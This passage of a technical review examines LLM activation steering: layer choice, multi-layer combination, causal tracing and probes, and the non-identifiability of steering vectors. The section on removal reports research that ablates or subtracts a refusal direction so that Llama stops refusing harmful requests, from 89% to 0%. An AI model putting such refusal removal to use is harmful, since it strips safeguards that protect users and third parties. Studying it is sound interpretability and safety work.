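Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, where they steer several personality traits together, using probe weights as steering vectors. Once the vector for an earlier trait is active, the activations differ from the unsteered ones a probe would normally be trained on. They therefore train each new probe on a mixture of unsteered activations and activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave higher trait scores at any given level of perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable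 a text is to a language model, which rises sharply when the text becomes incoherent). They attribute the failure of independently trained probes to the changed activations, but excessive total steering strength could also make text incoherent, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. The comparison also involves different traits, so it supports re-estimation for a single concept only by analogy.

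A gate could in principle deal with both problems, since it computes its strength from the current activation. For a direction d of length 1, a gate with w = −d and b = 4 adds exactly enough to bring the component along d up to 4. If the component is 1 at the first layer, the gate adds 3. If the component is then 4 at the next layer, the gate there adds nothing.

Gurgurov and colleagues train their gates on text that shows the desired attribute, with a penalty for departing from the best constant strength. They compared gates with constant-strength steering at every layer on nine models, using nine target languages and 14 behavioural directions. The gates scored higher on all nine models, by 1.3 to 21.9 points, on a measure that combines the presence of the attribute with the relevance of the answer. On general-knowledge and reasoning tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering,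 68.1% with gates and 62.3% with constant strength. The researchers had searched for the best constant strength, so a badly chosen total strength can't explain the whole gap. Both methods steer at every layer, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering at one layer would have worked as well.

### Does adding layers help?

The strongest result in favour of steering at several layers comes from Fawzi and colleagues. They applied vectors at every other layer from 6 to 28 of Qwen3.5-9B to steer it towards seven teaching moves, such as giving a hint, asking a student to justify a step or stating the answer. At α = 1.5, the model made the intended move in 81% to 89% of its replies, depending on the dataset. On 30 conversations with 282 turns, steering at these 12 layers did better than steering at layer 20 alone for all seven moves (p < 0.001 for each).

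They also tried to match the total push by scaling the layer-20 vector until its length equalled the "combined norm" of the 12 vectors at α = 1.5. That phrase could mean the square root of the sum of the squared lengths or the sum of the lengths. For 12 vectors of length 1, the first gives a push of 5.2 at layer 20 and the second a push of 18. Either is a large push for one layer. The 12-layer version's relevance and fluency dropped sharply beyond α = 2, and the single-layer version may also have been past its useful range. A fairer comparison would use the single layer at its own best strength and compare the two versions at equal fluency. For their comparison, they reported only how often each version made the intended move.

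Layer 20 may also have been the wrong layer. Fawzi and colleagues chose it because earlier work had steered Qwen models well there. Removing their trained vectors at layers 6 to 12 reduced success for six of the seven moves. Removing those at layers 14 to 20 reduced it for three, and removing those at layers 22 to 28 reduced it for none and improved it for one. When they trained vectors for only one group of layers at a time, the early group remained competitive with all 12 layers for four moves. The 12 trained vectors beat a strongly amplified vector at layer 20, but a well-tuned vector at an earlier layer, such as layer 10, might come much closer.

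Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, extend the idea of choosing a layer for each input, which Gadgil and colleagues had tested with one layer at a time. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B on yes-or-no questions about six traits, using up to five layers. A small network reads an embedding of the question and ranks the layers. The table shows the average probability of the intended answer for one trait, the desire to create allies, in Llama, where the unsteered figure is 81.2%:

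| Number of layers | Same layers for all questions, picked by individual effect | Same layers for all questions, picked by a score that needs no answers | Layers predicted for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3% | 81.7% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 84.3% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 92.0% | 97.1% |

The first column uses the layers with the largest average effects when steered one at a time, measured on these same questions. Steering three of them together does slightly worse than no steering, so layers that have strong effects individually don't necessarily work well together. Results in the other columns improve with each added layer.

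A third layer didn't always help, even when Nelwan and Wicaksono searched all 4,960 possible sets of three for each question. Among cases with room for improvement, the best set included one of the bottom three layers about a third of the time for Llama and 61% of the time for Aya. The vector does almost nothing in those layers, so in these cases the search was in effect choosing two layers, although it had to return three.

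Using more layers also damaged the text, though mostly in one setting. Nelwan and Wicaksono asked the steered models to explain their answers and found 942 explanations whose perplexity rose by more than 100. Of these, 915 came from steering Llama on the desire to create allies, with every vector at full strength. Within that group, the count rose from 30 with three layers to 261 with four and 624 with five.

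Nelwan and Wicaksono ran the same tests with each vector multiplied by 1/√K, where K is the number of layers. Weakening the vectors removed nearly all of these failures for the same trait in the same model, since no other combination of trait, model and strength rule had more than 17. The comparison suggests that the size of the push matters a great deal for them, although the two researchers put more stress on its direction when they explain why steering fails.

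The factor 1/√K doesn't fully equalise the total push either. It would if the vectors were equally long, orthogonal and unchanged as they passed through the blocks. In Llama, the vectors at the layers that matter have an average cosine similarity of 0.65, and those at neighbouring layers reach 0.92. With a similarity of 0.65, three vectors of length 1 add up to a length of 1.5 after scaling by 1/√K, and five add up to 1.9.

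Nelwan and Wicaksono also let the number of layers vary. Their method adds layers in the predicted order, runs a short test after each one and stops when the gain levels off. It used 2.6 layers on average in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. Compared with always using three layers, it kept almost all of the benefit and cut the average rise in perplexity in Llama from 9.4 to 5.6.

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, argue that steering at extra layers helps only if the layers' vectors are compatible. They take directions from sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They link two directions at successive layers if both are active on the same text, their cosine similarity exceeds 0.1, and the pair is more common on prompts with the target behaviour than on others. The steering vector for each layer is the average of its linked directions.

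To test whether the linking matters, they also put ordinary differences of means at the same layers and increased the number of layers from one to four. The reduction below is the fall in a toxicity score, and relative perplexity is the steered value divided by the unsteered one:

| Differences of means | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity reduction | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
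| Gemma, relative perplexity | 1.31 | 2.67 | 3.83 | 6.37 |
| Llama, toxicity reduction | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Llama, relative perplexity | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that applying these vectors at extra layers has no benefit and that perplexity collapses. The text clearly gets worse on Gemma, but on Llama, relative perplexity moves closer to 1, the unsteered level. Their own vectors, applied at four layers of Llama, lower relative perplexity to 0.10. They say values near zero indicate repetitive text.

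The flat toxicity figures are also suspicious. The reduction stays the same to three decimals on both models, which suggests that the score had already reached its minimum. If steering one layer had removed all the measurable toxicity, steering three more could only do harm. Every layer also received the same coefficient, so the total push grew with each one, which is when double-counting should damage the text.

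Other results in the same paper favour several layers. When Saadatinia and colleagues chose the best strength for each method within a fixed range of perplexity, ordinary vectors at three late layers did better than at a single layer in four of the five cases where both had a usable setting. On Gemma, for instance, toxicity fell by 0.070 with three layers and by 0.022 with one. On the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the multi-layer version reduced toxicity by 0.241 at a coefficient of −1, while the single-layer version reduced it by 0.209 at −4. The paper gives no perplexity for either Qwen run.

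The linked vectors do not always need several layers. In Llama, steering at one layer reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 0.193 at a relative perplexity of 1.04, while the full method reduced it by 0.128 at a relative perplexity of 1.49. In Gemma, however, restricting the vectors to one layer left no usable setting for reducing sycophancy.

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derive steering vectors by training adapters, small additions to a model's weights, for three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and pompous language. Each layer's steering vector is the average rate at which its activation changes as the adapter's strength rises from zero. The calculation holds the layer's input fixed, so each vector should contain only what that layer's own adapter contributes, which would avoid double-counting across layers.

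The table gives the average rate at which replies showed the requested styles. The effective number of layers is 1 divided by the sum of p², where p is each layer's share of the total squared length of the vectors. It equals 10 if ten layers split this total equally.

| Model | One layer | All layers | Effective number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 20.3 |
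| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 11.1 |

Steering at all layers helped Qwen considerably, made little difference to Gemma and hurt Mistral. About three quarters of Mistral's loss came from analogies, which fell from 16.6% to 0.3%. The gains didn't consistently rise or fall with the effective number of layers, and three models would be too few to establish a pattern anyway. The two setups also differed in training, since the all-layer vectors came from adapters trained at every layer and the single-layer vectors from adapters trained at one. The averages include replies to requests for two or three styles at once, so interference between styles may also contribute to the result.

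None of the four studies compares one layer with several at both equal total shift and equal fluency:

| Study | Result for several layers | Total shift | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | Better for all seven moves | Norms matched | Not part of the comparison |
| Nelwan and Wicaksono | Better with layers chosen for each question; fixed sets vary | Grows with layers; partly corrected by 1/√K | Measured, not matched |
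| Saadatinia and colleagues | No gain in the layer-count test; mostly better in the main comparison | Grows with layers in the layer-count test | Measured in the first; limited to a range in the second |
| Kunda and colleagues | Depends on the model | Not matched | Not part of the comparison |

Some of the apparent conflict between results arises because the studies combine layers in different ways. Steering at more layers tends to help when the vectors are trained together or chosen for each input. It is riskiest with ordinary differences of means applied at a fixed strength, as expected from the double-counting argument. It is still unknown whether steering at several layers can outperform steering at a single layer at its best strength.

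### Why removal needs more layers than addition

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compute the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They add this vector at one layer to make the model refuse harmless requests, but ablate its direction at every layer and token position to stop the model from refusing harmful ones.

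A vector added at one layer reaches every later block, but ablating a direction at one layer removes only what has accumulated up to that point. Later blocks can write the direction again, using other information in the prompt, such as the fact that it asks about explosives.

In the second toy model above, a prompt with the trait has components of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at successive layers. Here is what ablation does to them:

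| Where the direction is ablated | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Layer 2 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 4 only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| All four layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating at layer 2 leaves half of the final component, because the later blocks add it back. Ablating at layer 4 removes all of it, but by then the earlier blocks have already read the component and may have used it, for example to write "decline this request" in another direction. Self-repair by later layers would make removal at a single layer even less effective.

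Ablating the same direction at every layer also doesn't compound the effect, because repeating an ablation changes nothing. Adding the direction at every layer would require a much smaller α. However, ablation removes only that direction, and a model may have others that also produce refusal.

Subtracting a fixed vector is a cruder way to remove something, but it also seems to work better at several layers. Saadatinia and colleagues tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from refusing 100 harmful requests, 89% of which it normally refused. Subtracting a difference of means at layer 20 lowered the refusal rate to 69%, with a median perplexity of 30.4. Subtracting their linked vectors at five layers lowered it to 0%, with a median perplexity of 35.7. Fluency was therefore roughly comparable, though both perplexities were well above the unsteered model's 13.4. The single-layer vector came from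 activations on the prompt, while the linked vectors came from activations at the first word of the reply, where the reply becomes a refusal. This difference may account for some of the gap in refusal rates.

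## Whether the best layer for steering shows where a concept is held

Suppose that steering a 32-layer model towards politeness works best at layer 16. This shows only that some later part of the model responds to a vector added there, which doesn't establish that the model represents politeness at layer 16. The model may have computed politeness much earlier, and the part that responds may be many layers later.

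A toy model shows how far apart these can be. Block 4 writes an amount 1 of a concept into the residual stream whenever the prompt contains it. Block 12 is the only block that uses the concept to choose words. Every block removes a tenth of whatever amount reaches it. An experimenter takes prompts without the concept and adds an amount of 1 at one layer at a time:

| Layer | Natural amount on prompts with the concept | Added amount that reaches block 12 |
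|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 11 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0 |

Steering works best at layer 11, where the concept's natural amount is less than half its amount at layer 4. Steering also has some effect at layer 2, before the model has computed the concept on any prompt. At layer 12 the concept is still present, but steering there has no effect because no later block uses it. If every block added a tenth instead of removing a tenth, the earliest layer would be the best place to steer, although block 4 would still write the concept.

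### Comparing layers at equal strength

The results of a layer sweep also depend on how the experimenter sets the steering strength, α. Activation norms vary with depth, so the same α can be negligible relative to the activations at one layer and overwhelm them at another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by scaling α to the activations.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) first tests every layer at α = 1 and α = −1, although the same α can change the activations by a different relative amount at each layer. Raj then takes a window of nine layers around the best one, tests eight strengths at each, and chooses the final layer by comparing their best results. This method could still have missed a layer outside the window that needed a larger or smaller α.

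Matching the relative push doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same fraction may be too weak at one layer and ruin the text at another. Tuning the strength separately for each layer shows how well steering can work there, but as in the toy model, the layer where it works best need not be where the concept is held.

### Locating facts and editing them

Researchers met this problem earlier, when they tried to find where models store facts. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which works as follows:

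1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Keep the noise, but at one token and a few neighbouring layers, put back the MLP outputs from the clean run.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns. If step 3 brought "Seattle" back to 46%, the effect would be about 0.5. Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in fairly early layers and chose those layers for ROME, a method for editing facts. ROME changes the weights of one MLP so that it outputs a different vector for a given subject. This resembles steering at one token, except that the change is permanent.

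Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where editing works. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, and used ROME at nine layers to replace each with a falsehood. The rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise, so a rise from 2% to 98% scores 0.98.

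The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The relationship was weak partly because ROME almost always worked. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the relationship was just as weak where success varied more. When Hase and colleagues injected the same falsehoods by fine-tuning a single layer, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variance in success, and tracing explained another 0.2 percentage points. Across five editing tasks and four methods, the most tracing added was 3.2 points, in the task most like tracing itself, where the edit has to bring out the correct answer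 despite noise on the subject. Locating facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them didn't predict edit success either.

They explain this by suggesting that an edit at one layer can override information the model has accumulated at others. Many layers could then store a given fact, even though only some do. They still think tracing shows where a model carries factual information, and conclude that editing tests something different. Their evidence comes from short English statements of fact and two models with at most 6 billion parameters.

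Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran a similar test for truthfulness. They trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B and picked the 16 heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones. Adding differences of means at these heads improved the model's answers much more than adding them at 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). On its own, this result looks like good evidence that those 16 heads hold truthfulness.

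They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, and the advantage largely disappeared. Random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were enough on their own, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. The original advantage may have arisen because heads with poor probes yield noisy differences of means. The experiment shows that a successful edit at a head is weak evidence that the head encodes truthfulness. It doesn't show that truthfulness is spread over all the heads, because a trained edit might introduce truthful behaviour that the head had no part in before.

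Some later results are more favourable to localisation. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead of whole layers, and its edits were better than those of methods that rely on causal tracing. Finer localisation may therefore be useful, though other neurons might have worked equally well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects correlated with editing success at 0.98 in the model LLaDA, but at only 0.33 in Dream. The 0.98 doesn't directly contradict the −0.13, which compares different facts at the same layer.

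Tracing may also be too unstable to predict much. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, but if such shifts are common, noise in the tracing could partly explain why the relationship in GPT-J is weak.

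### Where a probe reads best and where steering works best

A probe is a more direct test of whether a layer contains a concept, and researchers sometimes choose the steering layer by probe accuracy. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared the two for emotions in three models that take text, sound and images. They number layers from 0:

| Model | Number of layers | Best probe layer | Best steering layer | Correlation across layers |
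|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The paper reports that steering in the right zone of Qwen is about 26 times as effective as steering at the best probe layer, layer 27. That figure is high partly because it compares four layers with one. Steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the probability that a separate classifier gave to joy by 0.549, against 0.021 at layer 27. Layer 18 alone raised it by 0.152 (95% interval −0.004 to 0.313), about seven times the effect at layer 27. A larger sweep gave an increase of 0.194 at layer 18 and almost nothing at layers 25 to 27, so the difference is probably real but much smaller than 26-fold.

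The distance between the peaks is also less informative than it looks. In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, the best steering layer, so the seven-layer gap depends on small differences near the top of a flat curve. Such curves seem to be common. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the probe score for a given model and concept varied by at most 0.04 between layers from three eighths of the way up the model onward. (The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it.) In MiniCPM, the uncertainty comes from the steering results, since steering towards joy at four layers had no detectable effect.

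Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works at layers where a probe can read the concept and enough layers remain to act on it. When they converted Qwen's intermediate activations directly into logits, emotion words typically first appeared among the 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23. By layer 27, the choice of word may already be fixed. The researchers turned the idea into a formula with two thresholds, one for probe accuracy and one for the number of remaining layers, and fitted both separately to each model. The formula matched the best steering layer in Qwen but was off by one layer in Phi-4 and by nine in MiniCPM. Because two thresholds were fitted to a single best layer in each model, the successes are weak support for the idea, and the failure in MiniCPM suggests that something else matters too.

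*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares probing and steering in speech recognition and finds that their agreement varies widely. For speaker sex in the Whisper model, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004, with probe accuracy peaking at layer 9 and the benefit of steering at layer 23. For speaker age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the peaks were at layers 13 and 12.

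*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for choosing a layer by how clearly it separates the examples. The paper takes the dot product of each training activation with v. Its measure, d′, is the difference between the two groups' average dot products, divided by the typical spread within a group. For the four politeness prompts used earlier to compute v, the dot products are 8 and 14 for the polite prompts and 2 and 0 for the curt ones. The averages differ by 10 and the spread is about 2.2, so d′ is about 4.5.

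They tested five behaviours in three models, with two-choice questions and with free-form answers. The table shows how much of the best layer's improvement they recovered (medians over models and behaviours):

| Setting | Activations used for v | Layer with highest d′ | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice questions | The answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Free-form answers | Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
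| Free-form answers | Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free-form answers | Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

So d′ can avoid most of the computation in a sweep, but this does not show that it finds where the concept is held. Hundia and colleagues considered only layers 10 to 31, leaving out early layers where they expected steering to work poorly. If many of the remaining layers work almost equally well, it is easy to recover most of the improvement. Hundia and colleagues also computed d′ from the same activations as v, so a high d′ may only mean that the difference of means is less noisy at that layer, which would improve steering regardless of where the model holds the concept.

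### A layer with half the network ahead of it

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, chose a layer partly by how much of the model came after it. The study compares how six models respond to prompts that put pressure on their values, but internal experiments were possible only on Llama-3.3-70B. Llama responded with a clarifying question to 42 of 100 requests that had a mildly objectionable premise, such as a message with an unkind tone.

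A probe on the last prompt token predicted which kind of response the model would give. Its balanced accuracy (0.5 for guessing) was 0.63 at layer 0 and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. A probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not produced any of these responses, reached 0.72, so some of the signal comes from how ambiguous the requests are.

Jalal-Kamali computed a vector from half the requests, as a difference of means at layer 40 of 80, and tested it on the other half. Jalal-Kamali describes layer 40 as the middle of the plateau with half the network still ahead, but it is nearer the plateau's start. At strengths of −12, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 12, the model asked for clarification on 0%, 4%, 16%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 86% of the test requests. The vector had length 1 and a typical activation had length 12.1, so the strongest interventions were about as long as the activation.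 The steady rise and the fluent text suggest that the vector did more than disrupt the model, but there was no comparison with a random vector of the same length.

The experiment provides little evidence about layer 40 in particular, because Jalal-Kamali didn't add the vector at any other layer. The probe doesn't single out layer 40 either, because its accuracy is nearly constant over 40 layers. An ablation test did include a random control. Removing the direction cut requests for clarification from 21 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction left them at 19 and 23. This is good evidence that the direction matters somewhere in the network, but it doesn't show where, because the test removed the direction at all 80 layers.

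### When several layers share the effect

Steering at several layers makes it even harder to attribute the effect to one of them. Suppose vectors at layers 10 and 20 together raise a politeness score by 10 points, and either alone raises it by 9. Removing one vector lowers the score by only 1 point, so each looks unimportant. If instead neither has any effect alone, removing either eliminates the whole 10-point gain, so each seems responsible for all of it. Experimenters therefore need to remove layers one at a time and also test each layer alone.

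In real models, the effects of steering at different layers combine unevenly. Wang and colleagues steered Qwen at 12 pairs of layers. For joy, 8 pairs had a larger effect than the sum of their two layers' separate effects. For sadness, 6 pairs had a smaller effect than the stronger of their two layers alone. Removing the vectors from a group of layers in PIVOT adds a further complication, because an optimiser had trained the remaining vectors to work alongside the removed ones.

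Self-repair can also hide a layer's contribution. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with probe weights at a single layer, chosen because probes worked well there, did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the shift was present at first but disappeared within a few layers. Steering across a range of layers made the shift last to the output. The single layer may therefore have held the concept even though steering there failed. Steering across the range may have worked because the extra vectors replaced what the later layers removed, so its success doesn't show that every layer in the range held the concept.

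### Evidence that would support a location

Testing where a concept is held requires an experiment on the signal that the model itself produces. The experimenter can use pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the concept is present. While the model runs on the prompt without the concept, the experimenter sets the activation's component along v at one layer to its value on the prompt with the concept, then measures how much of the difference between the two outputs this reproduces. The experiment can also be run in reverse, starting from the prompt with the concept and setting the component to its value on the prompt without it. The experimenter repeats both versions at every layer. The prompts determine the strength of the intervention, so α doesn't need to be tuned.

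In the toy model, restoring the natural amount at any layer from 4 to 11 delivers the same 0.48 to block 12, while restoring it at layer 2 or layer 12 has no effect. This shows which layers carry the concept from the block that writes it to the block that uses it, whereas the steering sweep showed only a peak at layer 11. The experimenter could find the block that writes the concept by restoring each block's own output instead of the running total, since only restoring block 4's output would have a positive effect.

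Tests on real models need several precautions. Changing activations by the same amount in a random direction at the same layer shows how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. Repeating the test with different wordings shows whether the result shifts, as it did for the Eiffel Tower. Freezing later layers' outputs can expose a contribution that self-repair would hide. Hase and colleagues found that tracing effects grew as they restored more neighbouring layers together, so a large effect from restoring a window of ten layers does not show that a fact is stored at the window's centre.

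Agreement between different methods is also useful evidence of where a concept is held. In both LLaDA and Dream, restoring activations, disabling MLPs and a gradient-based estimate identified the same tokens and layers, although editing in Dream also worked well over a much broader range of layers.

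## Why different vectors can produce the same output

Suppose adding a vector v at some layer makes a model polite. If many other vectors work equally well at that layer, v's success is weak evidence that the model itself represents politeness with v. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that for any steering vector, infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions produce the same output. Their algebra is correct, but real models meet its conditions only approximately, which changes what the result implies about them.

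### The null-space argument

Their experimenter has white-box access to one layer, adds αv there and observes the logits. Two vectors v and v′ are observationally equivalent if

F(h + αv) = F(h + αv′) for every prompt and every strength α

where F stands for all the computation between that layer and the logits. A steering vector is identifiable if no other vector is observationally equivalent to it. Two vectors that differ only in length count as the same vector, because a change in α makes up the difference.

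Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that F has a Jacobian J almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different values of the trait, and that J has rank at least 1. The rank of J is the number of independent directions it responds to, so the last assumption means only that some change to the activations at this layer affects the logits. If the rank is r, the null space of J has d − r dimensions.

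Proposition 1 states that, within the linear approximation, no steering vector is identifiable. The proof is short:

1. Take any v₀ in the null space, so that Jv₀ = 0, and let v′ = v + v₀.
2. Then Jv′ = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.
3. The steered logits are approximately the unsteered logits plus αJv, so v and v′ give the same result at every α. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, which gives infinitely many choices of v′.

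The two-token model from the beginning of this report shows how different these vectors can be. The rows of J were (1, 0, 1) for "thanks" and (0, 1, 1) for "whatever", and J mapped n = (1, 1, −1) to zero. Adding multiples of n to v = (3, −1, 0) gives:

| Vector | Change in the two logits at α = 1 | Cosine similarity with v |
|---|---|---|
| v = (3, −1, 0) | (3, −1) | 1 |
| v + n = (4, 0, −1) | (3, −1) | 0.92 |
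| v − 3n = (0, −4, 3) | (3, −1) | 0.25 |
| v − 10n = (−7, −11, 10) | (3, −1) | −0.19 |

The last vector points slightly away from v and still has exactly the same effect on the logits.

Ablating the direction n from any of the four vectors leaves the same remainder, (7/3, −5/3, 2/3), which is the part that affects the output of J. So even where Proposition 1 holds in full, the logits still determine this part of v, but not v's component in the null space.

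### Where the proof falls short of real models

The proof requires a nonzero vector in the null space of J, but none of the three assumptions guarantees one. The toy J has two rows and three columns, so it must map some direction to zero. Adding a third token with the row (0, 1, 0) would leave only the zero vector in the null space. Real vocabularies are much larger than d. Gemma-2-2B has 256,000 tokens and a d of 2,304, so its J could easily have rank 2,304, which would also leave only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the rank could be as high as d but say that it is lower in practice, so the proposition depends on a measurement of the rank.

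There are also reasons to expect very few exactly null directions. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) work out how a null space passes from layer to layer. Layer normalisation ignores certain changes to its input, but this does not create new null directions in each block, because the residual connection carries those changes past the block unaltered to later layers. As long as each layer's I + B is invertible, the null space has as many dimensions at an early layer as at a late one.

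In GPT-2, adding the same number to every entry of an activation doesn't change the logits, whatever the prompt and however large the number. Each layer normalisation subtracts the average of the activation's entries, so the added number has no effect on what any block computes. The residual connections carry it past the blocks, but the normalisation just before the logits has no residual connection around it and removes the number completely. The conclusion of Proposition 1 therefore holds for GPT-2 even without the linear approximation, since v and v + c(1, 1, …, 1) are observationally equivalent for every c. But this is only one dimension out of 768 in the smallest version, so it adds little to the ambiguity of v. Llama and Qwen, the families that Venkatesh and Kurapath tested, normalise without subtracting the average, so they don't have this null direction. Their final normalisation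 removes almost all the effect of the last activation's overall length, but the corresponding direction at an earlier layer varies with the prompt.

That variation matters because the definition requires v and v′ to agree on every prompt, and each prompt has its own J. In the detailed version of the proof, Venkatesh and Kurapath write "for all prompts" but take v₀ from the null space of a single J. Here is the toy model with a second prompt, on which "whatever" no longer depends on the third entry:

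| | Rows of J | Effect of v = (3, −1, 0) | Effect of v′ = (4, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Prompt 2 | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |

At α = 0.5, both vectors multiply the odds of "thanks" over "whatever" by 7.4 on the first prompt. On the second, v still multiplies them by 7.4, but v′ multiplies them by only 4.5. No nonzero v₀ would preserve the output on both prompts, because the null directions for prompt 1 are the multiples of (1, 1, −1) and those for prompt 2 are the multiples of (1, 0, −1). Each further prompt adds constraints on v₀ and can only shrink the shared null space. The assumption that prompts are varied therefore makes the proposition's conclusion harder to satisfy, and the proof never uses it.

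Later tokens add still more rows, because J describes only how the activation at the last position affects the next token, and the altered activation can also affect every later position through attention. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate Jacobian for each distance between the token whose activation changes and the token affected. To guarantee that v and v′ produce the same 200-word answer, v₀ must be in the null space of all these Jacobians, not only the one for the next token.

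The argument is also restricted to small α. Suppose the logit of "thanks" contains a term x², where x is the amount added along some direction. The slope at x = 0 is zero, so the direction counts as null under J. Adding 0.1 raises the logit by 0.01, which is negligible, but adding 3 raises it by 9. Venkatesh and Kurapath state this restriction and leave the exact, nonlinear case for future work. They also say that the error is negligible up to α = 3, because classifiers gave similar scores to texts steered with and without an extra vector. But those extra vectors were random vectors orthogonal to v, not null vectors, and a politeness score is too coarse to measure an error in the logits.

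Finally, under their definition, only the logits are observable, although an experimenter with white-box access can also read the activations at later layers. GPT-2's constant shift doesn't change the logits, but it is visible in the residual stream.

### An estimate from the wrong matrix

In an appendix to version 4 of the paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate how large the null space is. They ran 200 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and recorded activations at three depths. From these they computed the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries of the activation vary together across prompts. They counted its singular values above 0.01 as the effective rank and treated all remaining directions as null. (A singular value of a covariance matrix is the variance of the activations along one direction.)

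The covariance matrix shows in which directions the activations vary, while J shows which changes the logits respond to. A direction in which the activations don't vary at all can still affect the logits. For example, if all the prompts give activations with the same third entry, the variance of that entry is zero, but on the toy model's second prompt, adding 1 to it raises the logit of "thanks" by 1. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that a direction with a strong average effect on the final layer can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in the activations. They also cite Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, who used averaged Jacobians to find directions tied to words the model might produce, and found that these directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

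Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge in their limitations section that they haven't verified that the two null spaces coincide, but their detailed proof cites the covariance counts as the effective rank of J.

Two hundred prompts would be too few even if the covariance were the right matrix to measure. Two hundred points vary around their average in at most 199 independent directions, just as two points always lie on a line. With d = 4,096, the method would give a null space of at least 95% of all directions for any model. With d = 2,048, the minimum would be 90%.

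The printed percentages also contain an error. The paper defines the null-space fraction as (d − rank)/d, but its figures don't match the values of d it gives. The last column here is arithmetic from the paper's own formula:

| Model | Depth | Effective rank | Printed fraction | Fraction with the stated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, d = 4,096 | One quarter | 57 | 94.3% | 98.6% |
| | One half | 59 | 94.1% | 98.6% |
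| | Three quarters | 63 | 93.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen, d = 2,048 | One quarter | 139 | 86.1% | 93.2% |
| | One half | 127 | 87.3% | 93.8% |
| | Three quarters | 116 | 88.4% | 94.3% |

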